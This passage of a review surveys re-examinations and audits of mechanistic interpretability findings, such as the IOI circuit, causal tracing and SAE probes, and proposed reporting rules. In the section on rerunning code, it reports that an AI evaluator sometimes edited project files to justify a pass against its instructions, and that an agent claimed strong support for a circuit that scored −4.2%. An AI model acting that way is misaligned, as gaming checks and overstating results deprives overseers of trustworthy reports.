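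The guarantee also doesn't automatically cover a hypothesis that the researcher revises during the study. Suppose a researcher finds that a circuit fails on some prompts, adds two heads and tests it again on the same data. The new heads may have helped only because of random features of those prompts. The researcher can avoid this by testing each revised circuit on new prompts and dividing the allowed error among the versions. For example, with an overall error rate of 5% and a limit of five versions, each version would get 1%.

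## What happened when well-known findings were re-examined

Researchers can re-examine a published finding by rerunning the original experiment, reanalysing it with a different method or comparison, or extending the claim to new prompts, models or uses. A failure means something different in each case. If a rerun gives a different number, the likely causes are a bug, an unreported choice or chance. If a reanalysis changes the conclusion, the original number may be right but support a different claim. If an extension fails, the finding may still be true in the original setting.

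Most published re-examinations in this field are reanalyses or extensions, and many do some of both.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues claimed that their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding whichever name occurs twice. They also reported the first evidence against their own circuit. A complete circuit should still match the full model after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit did match when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed in logit difference by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's normal logit difference.

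An automated search later found the main heads again. The search, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It replaces each connection's value with the one from a corrupted sentence, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions hardly change. On 50 sentences from one template, the search took eight minutes and left nine heads. All nine were among the original 26, and together they could do the task.

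The search missed the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. With a more lenient threshold it found them, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. Its accuracy also depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated connections in the published circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 with their preferred settings, 0.59 when they judged each deletion by logit difference, and 0.54 when they used zero ablation. These scores measure agreement with the published circuit, so they can't show that the circuit is correct. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both papers, so the rediscovery isn't fully independent.

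The original 87% is an average that conceals wide variation between sentences, as Miller and colleagues found. To look for the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran the circuit on a million pairs of ordinary IOI sentences. One sentence in each pair was the prompt, and the other supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

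KL divergence = average of ln(model's probability / circuit's probability), weighted by the model's probabilities

The measure is zero when the circuit's and the model's predictions are identical. A value of 0.59 means the circuit gives the words the model expects about 1.8 times less probability than the model does, since e^0.59 ≈ 1.8. The table shows results for pairs whose sentences share the same place and object, as in the original dataset. The greater-than circuit is also from GPT-2 small, while the docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, is from a smaller model.

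| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

One of the worst IOI cases was a typical sentence for the task, in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence. The divergence between the two outputs was 7.07, a factor of nearly 1,200.

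Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is speculative, since the dataset has only eight objects and a basketball also appears in several of the worst cases. Part of the gap may also come from their use of resample ablation, where Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. When the two sentences could differ in place and object as well, the average divergence rose to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by arguing that the published explanation doesn't depend on the place or object. But the test gives the circuit a mixture of two unrelated sentences, which the network never normally processes, so the matched pairs are better evidence.

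### Prompts on which the IOI algorithm should fail

The published algorithm can't choose between the two names if both occur twice, so Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 small would fail on such sentences. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The prediction was useful but only partly right, because the model still chose correctly in about three quarters of the cases that the algorithm can't solve.

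Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". They used 200 prompts of each type and divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

| Times the right name occurs | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
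|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The first row nearly repeats the original test, and the result is close to the original 87%. In the other two rows, the circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain.

The cause was the way researchers run a circuit alone. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names. Wang and colleagues included these heads' connections only at the second "John", because no others mattered on ordinary IOI sentences. Running the circuit therefore ablates the same signals from the second "Mary". In the full model, a later head divides its attention between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John". In effect, the ablation marks "John" as the name to avoid. The original test could not have revealed this because ordinary IOI sentences repeat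 only one name.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the longer sentences. The two they found contained all the heads of the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. The list of heads therefore extended well to the new prompts, but the description of what the heads compute did not, which epidemiologists would call a failure of transportability. The original circuit's high scores on the new prompts were closer to information bias, because the measuring procedure supplied part of the answer.

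### The same task in other models

Two studies from 2026 extend the IOI findings beyond one trained network. *The price of knowing how a network computes* compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds. It looks for the smallest set of heads that scores at least 0.9 on a measure of sufficiency for the task. In GPT-2 small, this set was three of the four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads and the other models needed two or three.

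The three S-inhibition heads don't output names, so they can be sufficient only while the rest of the network is running. Their sufficiency therefore doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit, and it fits Wang and colleagues' account of what these heads do. The size of "the circuit" also depends heavily on how "sufficient" is defined.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searches six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, for a small subspace of activations that controls the answer. Intervening on this subspace reversed the preferred name in every model on held-out sentence frames and names. Intervening on the direction in which activations vary most did not. The researchers chose the size of each subspace by its causal effect, so testing on held-out prompts guards against a chance result but doesn't rule out that the fitted intervention itself created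 the reversal.

The larger models also had more than one route to the answer. The researchers removed the subspace at the repeated name, at the end of the sentence, or at both, and scored the model's remaining ability on a scale where 1 is intact and 0.5 is chance. In five of the six models, removing it at only one position left a score between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing it at both left at most 0.55. In GPT-2 small, removing it at the repeated name alone reduced the score to 0.52, so a researcher who knew only that model could underestimate how much a larger one relies on backup routes.

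### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls a fact. The method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores activations from the original run, one place at a time:

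Tracing effect = probability of the right answer with the activation restored − probability without it

For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.5, restoring it would have recovered (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the lost probability.

On average, the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had large effects at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks recall the fact, and developed an editing method called ROME that changes the weights of one such block. They also showed exceptions, such as "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive word was "Madame" rather than the last token.

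Some of the same researchers repeated the tracing on another model, GPT-J, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) and found a similar pattern, along with a strong effect in the earliest attention layers that GPT-2 XL had not shown. The average pattern was therefore not limited to one model, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that it is much weaker when measured by logit difference than by probability.

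In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a fact to a layer shows which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers. They scored each edit mainly by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. They then used a regression to compare how well the layer and the tracing effect predicted that score.

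| Predictor | Share of variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact added only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

These results could hide a modest benefit from tracing, because ROME scored close to the maximum at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing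 still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, which is also the best token for ROME to target on average. Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override the stored fact. Makelov and colleagues give a similar explanation, that an edit can create a new route to the answer. In both cases the error is about which quantity is being estimated. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact in a normal run, while an edit measures where changing the weights can alter the answer.

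### Later work on locating facts

The relationship between tracing and editing differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked over a much wider range of layers. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream. These correlations compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues' main analysis compared individual facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't contradict their findings.

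Tracing an individual fact can also give unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the example of three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that should all end in "Paris". Tracing pointed to a different layer for each prompt (16, 12 and 20). This is only one fact, but it illustrates why an average over hundreds of prompts may be a poor guide to any single prompt.

Researchers may have been locating the wrong step when using localisation to choose where to edit a model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select the extraction components because these have large direct effects on the output, but edits there are less robust. If this is right, localisation could still help with editing if researchers located the lookup step by other means.

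In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 attention heads chosen with probes. Wang and Veitch repeated this in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. At first the chosen heads seemed special, because adjusting them worked much better than adjusting random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

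But the choice of heads and the adjustments came from the same activations, so heads that suited the probe may also have received better adjustments. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best adjustment they could find for each set of heads. With these adjustments, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The researchers also trained adjustments for 24 single heads picked at random. Five worked as well as full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

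This is strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit. It is weaker evidence that the chosen heads play no special role in the unedited model, because training can give a head an influence it doesn't normally have. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

### Two explanations of learned group multiplication

The dispute over group multiplication is about how to interpret a network rather than where in it to find a behaviour. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the ways of reordering five cards. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine two such operations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, they argued that the networks turn each operation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer.

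Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network later that year and described a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of operations that share a property, such as moving the first card to the second position. On their account, the network combines many facts about which cosets the operations belong to and never multiplies matrices.

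A simplified example with three cards shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose b swaps the first two cards and a then swaps the last two. The card in position 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, the card in position 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and the card in position 3 goes to 2.

In the matrix account, each reordering is a grid of zeros and ones that records where every card goes. The score for a candidate answer c is

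Score of c = trace of P(a) · P(b) · P(c)⁻¹

where P(a) is the grid for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. This equals the number of cards that c sends to the right place. In the coset account, one unit might detect that b sends card 1 to position 2 and that a sends position 2 to position 3, then add a vote for every c that sends card 1 to position 3. Adding up all such votes gives the same total. Both methods give the right answer a score of 3, three of the other reorderings a score of 1, and the remaining two a score of 0.

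Evidence from the outputs can't distinguish between the accounts in this example, however many pairs a researcher tests. The problem is non-identifiability, not confounding or chance. But real networks also use other matrices, where the match is less simple, so evidence about individual neurons can still favour one account.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues partly reconciled the two explanations. They described structure that both earlier papers had missed and combined parts of each explanation. They then tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. Five cards can be reordered in 120 ways, which makes 14,400 pairs of reorderings to check. The proof was about three times as fast as checking them all, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Neither earlier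 explanation alone gave a useful guarantee. The test is demanding and the result is a good sign for the combined account, but more than half of the networks did not get a guarantee that strong.

### SAE features compared with simpler tools

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would be useful for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, as well as for explanation. A test of usefulness has to compare them with the best simple alternative, just as a trial of a new drug should usually compare it with the best existing treatment instead of a placebo.

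In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, using either sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or the original activations. They expected the features to help most under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. SAE probes did win on some datasets, but two equally good methods would each win on about half, so a researcher who reported only the wins could make either look valuable.

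"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes improves a toolkit of methods. For each dataset, validation data was used to pick the best method, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from a set that also included SAE probes. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

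Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar findings in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of request that differed from the training data, where probes on SAE features did distinctly worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research lower priority.

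The two results are less independent than they look, because some researchers worked on both. They also concern only one use of SAEs. Unlike a linear probe, which needs labelled examples of a known concept, an SAE may suggest a concept nobody thought to label. Both results correct the same error, a missing comparison, which selective reporting sometimes makes worse.

### Findings that carried over

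Some findings have held across training and model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Abilities and the kinds of component that support them appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. The specific heads sometimes changed and circuit size fluctuated, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

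This success concerns the roles that heads play, not which heads play them, and the distinction affects what counts as a replication. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared circuits from versions of a model trained to choose the next step of a proof. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to that of random circuits, while the overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads was much higher. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule chose among them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply. A high overlap can therefore be an artefact of the comparison, and showing that components do the same job requires testing what they do.

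The greater-than circuit has held up fairly well. Hanna, Liu and Variengien proposed in 2023 that GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with the help of MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues' automated search found all five types of component in the original circuit. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and the manual analysis had already found all 68. In the matched adversarial test, the circuit's top answers were acceptable even in the ten worst cases. The circuit failed Shi and colleagues' strict tests for an ideal circuit, so it is a good approximation but not exact.

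In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied the same task with a different method. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and used it to build an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They then took the features that most influenced the likely answers and, for about 100 starting years, measured how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible year.

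Several influential features did promote larger numbers, and some were active on larger numbers in ordinary text. The method found them without the many patching experiments of the original study. But the features didn't closely match the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had described:

- One leading feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90.
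- Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, more like a memorised case than a comparison.
- A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- Others seemed to follow different patterns, such as promoting even numbers after odd ones.

Goodfire describes the results as a replication that also suggests differences in how the two methods divide up the computation. They seem to be a replication only in a broad sense, because they support the claim that late MLP layers compare numbers but don't confirm the original neurons' behaviour. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the researchers hand-picked clear or interesting features from a single prompt. They suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner result.

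### Verdicts

| Finding | Type of re-examination | What held | What didn't hold | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IOI circuit's heads | Reanalysis and extension | The roles of the main heads | The idea that the list is complete and works on every sentence | Averages that hide failures |
| The IOI algorithm | Extension to new prompts | The same heads are active | The rule "remove repeated names" | Transportability, and a test that supplied part of the answer |
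| Causal tracing | Rerun on a new model, then extension to editing | The average importance of the last subject token | Tracing as a guide to where to edit a given fact | Two different estimands |
| Truthfulness in 16 heads | Reanalysis with trained adjustments | Adjusting the heads changes answers | A successful edit as evidence of location | Fitting the intervention to the result |
| Learned group multiplication | Reanalysis | Parts of both explanations | Either explanation as a complete account | Non-identifiability |
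| SAE features as probes | Reanalysis with stronger baselines | The features contain useful information | A consistent advantage over simple probes | Missing comparison |
| Circuits across training and scale | Extension | Algorithms and types of component | The same individual heads and circuit size | None found for the claim about roles |
| The greater-than circuit | Reanalysis with several methods | The main components and the comparison of numbers | An exact match between neurons and learned features | Possibly selection |

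Counting the rows of this table would not give a meaningful failure rate, because few of the verdicts are a plain yes or no, and splitting a claim differently would change the count. The rows also aren't independent, since several concern the same tasks in GPT-2 small and some people worked on both the original studies and the re-examinations.

The larger problem is that re-examined findings are not a representative sample of published claims. Researchers tend to re-examine findings that are famous, easy to test or suspicious, and a surprising reversal is probably easier to publish than a confirmation. Suppose a field has published 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. If researchers re-examine 20% of the wrong claims and 5% of the sound ones, they will test 40 of each, and half of the re-examined claims will fail even though only a fifth of all claims are wrong. Selection could also make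 the failure rate among re-examined claims lower than the rate across the field, because famous findings may have been checked more carefully before publication.

Automated checks can cover more studies, but a high failure count may be weak evidence against the findings. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to rerun 30 interpretability projects and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and many failures were problems such as missing packages or mismatched array sizes. One human-written project lacked the code for two reported experiments, which prevents others from checking those results but doesn't make them false.

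Replications of famous results by AI agents are also doubtful, because the agents may already know the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 could list heads in the IOI circuit and their roles from memory, with some mistakes. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, an agent trying to replicate the IOI circuit concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance.

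## Audits of published papers and proposed reporting rules

Re-examining a finding usually takes new experiments. An audit takes less work because it only checks what researchers reported and whether their evidence supports it, so it can cover papers that nobody has tried to replicate.

### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu audited papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a result supports a particular causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway. One person coded ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and methods like DAS. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The coder judged that five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required.

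Two people then coded 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Again, neither found a section on assumptions. The design almost guarantees this result, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust, because the coders couldn't see the sections of the main text. On this point, the 30 papers add very little to the original ten.

| What the two coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
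|---|---|---|
| What type of claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests them | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a score takes the place of stated assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

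In the last row, the coders agreed on 77% of papers and would have agreed on about 60% by chance, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.43. Of the 30 papers, 19 had this problem if the milder judgement is used for each disagreement, and 26 if the harsher one is used. When the 30 papers were coded again, kappa between the new codes and the milder judgements was 0.25 for this question and 0.08 for whether the paper states its assumptions.

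Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since coders would easily agree about clearly stated assumptions. That may be true, but coders who see only an abstract could also disagree because they are guessing about the rest of the paper.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is, because they chose the ten papers deliberately and the 30 codings depend heavily on the coder. Ten papers would be too few even if they had been chosen at random. If 26% of all papers had a section on assumptions, about 5% of random samples of ten would contain no paper with one.

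Joshi and colleagues audited the wording of 185 claims and flagged about half as open to too strong a reading. That share also depends on the coder. Seven language models given the same instructions flagged between 34% and 66% of the claims. One paper that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the coding was worded too strongly even though several groups had replicated its findings.

### Errors in the audit

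Some descriptions in Lin and Liu's audit are wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads for the IOI task and never considered parallel pathways. The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness test with an example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel. They also reported backup heads. Lin and Liu coded the paper as having no test of its assumptions, although the completeness test is one.

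Lin and Liu also misdescribe the work of Huang and colleagues, who swapped activations between prompts and ended their paper by questioning whether neurons are the right units to study. Lin and Liu write that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons and assumed that these were the right units. They also list Makelov and colleagues as assuming that a patched subspace was the only cause of an effect, despite crediting them elsewhere with showing that it might not be.

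These errors are a good reason to distrust the codes that required more judgement. They don't change the finding that none of the ten papers had a dedicated section, which is easy to check.

### Validating a result and identifying a cause

Lin and Liu's main argument, which doesn't depend on their counts, is that researchers can validate a result without identifying its cause. Validation shows that an intervention changed the output as expected, while identification requires a reason to attribute that change to the proposed mechanism instead of another one.

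When either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, a circuit with only one of them can have perfect faithfulness. To claim that the model performs the task in that head, a paper must also assume that no other component could do the same job, which the faithfulness score doesn't test.

Other methods have similar gaps. Steering with an SAE feature doesn't test whether the SAE divides the activations the way the model does. If ablating a neuron associated with a concept has no effect, the model may still use the concept but represent it across many neurons.

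The distinction is less sharp than Lin and Liu suggest, because some scores do test assumptions. They list completeness both as a validation score that researchers wrongly rely on and, under the name "circuit completeness", as an assumption that researchers should test. It would be more useful to ask which assumption each score tests and which assumptions remain untested.

### Rerunning the code

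Bai and colleagues had an AI agent rerun 30 projects. AI had produced 20 of them, of which ten tried to replicate known results and ten studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were human-written repositories, including the code for causal tracing and ROME.

The evaluator, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, used a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items, such as whether the conclusions matched the recorded results, whether the code ran and whether the finding held in a new model. It evaluated each project three times and counted an item as failed if the project failed it in any run.

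Three of the researchers served as the human experts, with one assigned to each project. They used the same checklist and found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the experts had missed. The figure of 51 is doubtful, because the paper's per-project averages imply about 68. Some of the extra failures are also minor, such as repeated code, which is inefficient but doesn't make a causal claim false. The evaluator failed 19 of the 30 projects for repeated code, but it agreed with the experts on that item only 30–40% of the time.

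Bai and colleagues measured agreement as the share of checklist items on which the evaluator and the expert gave the same verdict. Agreement was 89% for coherence, 81% for reproducibility and 81% for generalisability. Unlike kappa, these figures don't correct for chance. If two judges each passed 90% of items at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The experts gave the evaluator's reasoning at least 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own system.

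Some failures appeared only when the evaluator ran the code. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for the circuit. The rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The human expert had found nothing wrong. In other projects, the evaluator tried to repeat the work and found missing files or unstated rules for selecting data. Checking the code also answered a criticism of one project. An expert had objected to an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium, but the code switched only after another model failed to load.

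Other serious failures were visible without running anything. In a project on unanswerable questions, the project's own results showed that ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

Bai and colleagues tested two restricted evaluators to measure the value of running code. One that was given only the written report agreed with the experts on 85% of coherence items but just 26% of reproducibility items. One that could read the code but not run it agreed on 57% of reproducibility items. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of running code, because the restricted evaluators tended to mark projects as failing too readily.

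The experts also caught 20 failures that the evaluator missed. In one, a report presented an effect of +0.13 as evidence from several tasks when it came only from a translation task. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Human review therefore still seems necessary, although the experts took 2.2 hours per project on average and the evaluator usually took an hour or less.

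The failure rates are weak evidence about published research, because two thirds of the projects came from an AI agent. All 20 of those projects failed to report statistical uncertainty properly, compared with four of the ten human-written ones. Rerunning code can also fail to reveal an error, since code that ablates the wrong numbers will give the same wrong result again.

### The proposed rules

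Lin and Liu propose that journals and conferences require five things:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, the abstract names the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers report a test, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
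5. The paper discusses what would remain of its conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

The fourth rule is weaker than it looks, since researchers can satisfy it by describing a test they haven't run.

Joshi and colleagues offer a shorter checklist. Researchers using it name the exact quantity they measured, compare the level of their evidence with the level of their claim on Pearl's causal hierarchy, list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and say what they varied and where the result applies. The checklist needs some editing because it classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the audit in the same paper counts "encodes" as one of the strongest kinds of claim, so researchers could follow the checklist and still fail the audit.

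Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field should develop shared guidelines gradually instead of adopting a finished set. They propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time after publication. Useful practices would become guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. The platform would also record which claims depend on which results, so it could warn readers if someone later disproved an assumption.

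One illustration of an audit uses an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the data, corrupted prompts and baselines, and reproduce the main plots. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use logit difference instead, several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one, so the study's central claim fails even though its results were reproducible.

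### Applying a checklist to one claim

The table applies questions from these proposals to an invented claim, "head 9 causes refusal". In the example, researchers chose this head, in one layer of a chat model, because patching it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

| Question | Invented answer | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code alter the right head? | Yes, in a tiny model with a known answer | None, but a "no" would rule out publication |
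| What exactly did the researchers measure? | How often the model refuses harmful requests after they patch in head 9's activation from a harmless version | "Causes refusal" becomes "patching head 9 makes the model refuse less often" |
| How large is the effect on new prompts? | The refusal rate falls from 96% to 61% | "Less often" becomes "61% of the time instead of 96%" |
| Does another replacement value give the same result? | With mean ablation, the rate falls only to 74% | "Patching" becomes "replacing the activation of", and "61%" becomes "61–74%, depending on the replacement" |
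| Is the head enough to produce refusal? | Copying its activation into harmless requests raises refusals only from 2% to 5% | The researchers can't call it "the refusal mechanism" |
| Does it affect anything else? | The model also corrects fewer false statements | They can't call it "a refusal head" without mentioning this |
| Where does the result hold? | On role-play requests, the rate falls only from 90% to 87% | Add "on direct requests in English to this model" |
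| Which assumption remains untested? | The replacements might work through a dormant pathway | Add that the model may not normally use the head this way |

The researchers could then write, for example: "Replacing head 9's activation lowered this model's refusal rate on direct requests in English from 96% to 61–74%, depending on what we replaced it with. It also made the model correct false statements less often, and barely changed how often the model refused role-play requests. We have not shown that the model normally uses head 9 to refuse."

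This wording is much less quotable than "head 9 causes refusal", but it is more useful, because a developer who believed the original claim might monitor head 9 to predict refusals, and the monitor could fail on role-play requests. The researchers could justify some of the stronger wording with further experiments, such as testing whether later neurons stay within their normal ranges after the patch.

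### Objections to the rules

Some researchers think prediction and control are enough. Joshi and colleagues discuss an argument by Nanda and colleagues (2025) that researchers should choose measurable tasks connected to their ultimate goal and judge progress by results on those tasks. On this view, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests is valuable even if no one can explain why it works.

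Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the real goal. They cite SAE probes that did worse when the type of text changed. Lan and colleagues add that the claim "the model steers well" still needs a definition and a benchmark that resembles real use.

The pragmatists seem right about tools that developers can test under the conditions of use. Such a test can show that a probe fails on new text without identifying a mechanism. The reply to them is stronger when no such test is possible. A developer who wants to detect deception in future models may have no confirmed examples to test on, and then has to rely on an explanation of why the method should work. Even a purely practical claim needs several rows of the table, including those on new prompts and where the result holds. Lin and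 Liu's rules would exempt papers that avoid causal language, but "steering reduces refusals" is a causal claim even if the researcher has no interest in mechanisms.

Another objection is that exploratory work needs freedom, and that researchers don't yet know which practices should become standard. Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from an informal start, but answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as patching are likely to last. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration. Both replies work for a short checklist, but a numbered section on assumptions could be a burden for someone reporting a single odd feature. It would be reasonable to let researchers label such work as exploratory and require the full list only when they claim to have found a mechanism.

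The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can complete checklists by rote. A researcher could paste "we assume that patching does not activate dormant pathways" into every paper and never test it. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from boilerplate, but this requires expert judgement, which is often scarce. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their AI evaluator, which tended to give a pass where the checklist was ambiguous.

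### Whether reporting rules work

Lan and colleagues base their case partly on two precedents from other fields, MIAME and GRADE. MIAME lists the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. But Lan and colleagues give no evidence that either made findings more reliable, and their own platform has no users yet.

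The closest precedents in medicine are CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, and STROBE, a similar one for observational studies in epidemiology. Trial reports have tended to be more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT, but this is weak evidence that the checklist is the cause, since those journals may also have stricter editors. The effect of STROBE is harder to establish, because differences between papers from before and after its publication may reflect an existing trend. More complete reporting makes errors easier for readers to find, but it doesn't guarantee more accurate findings.

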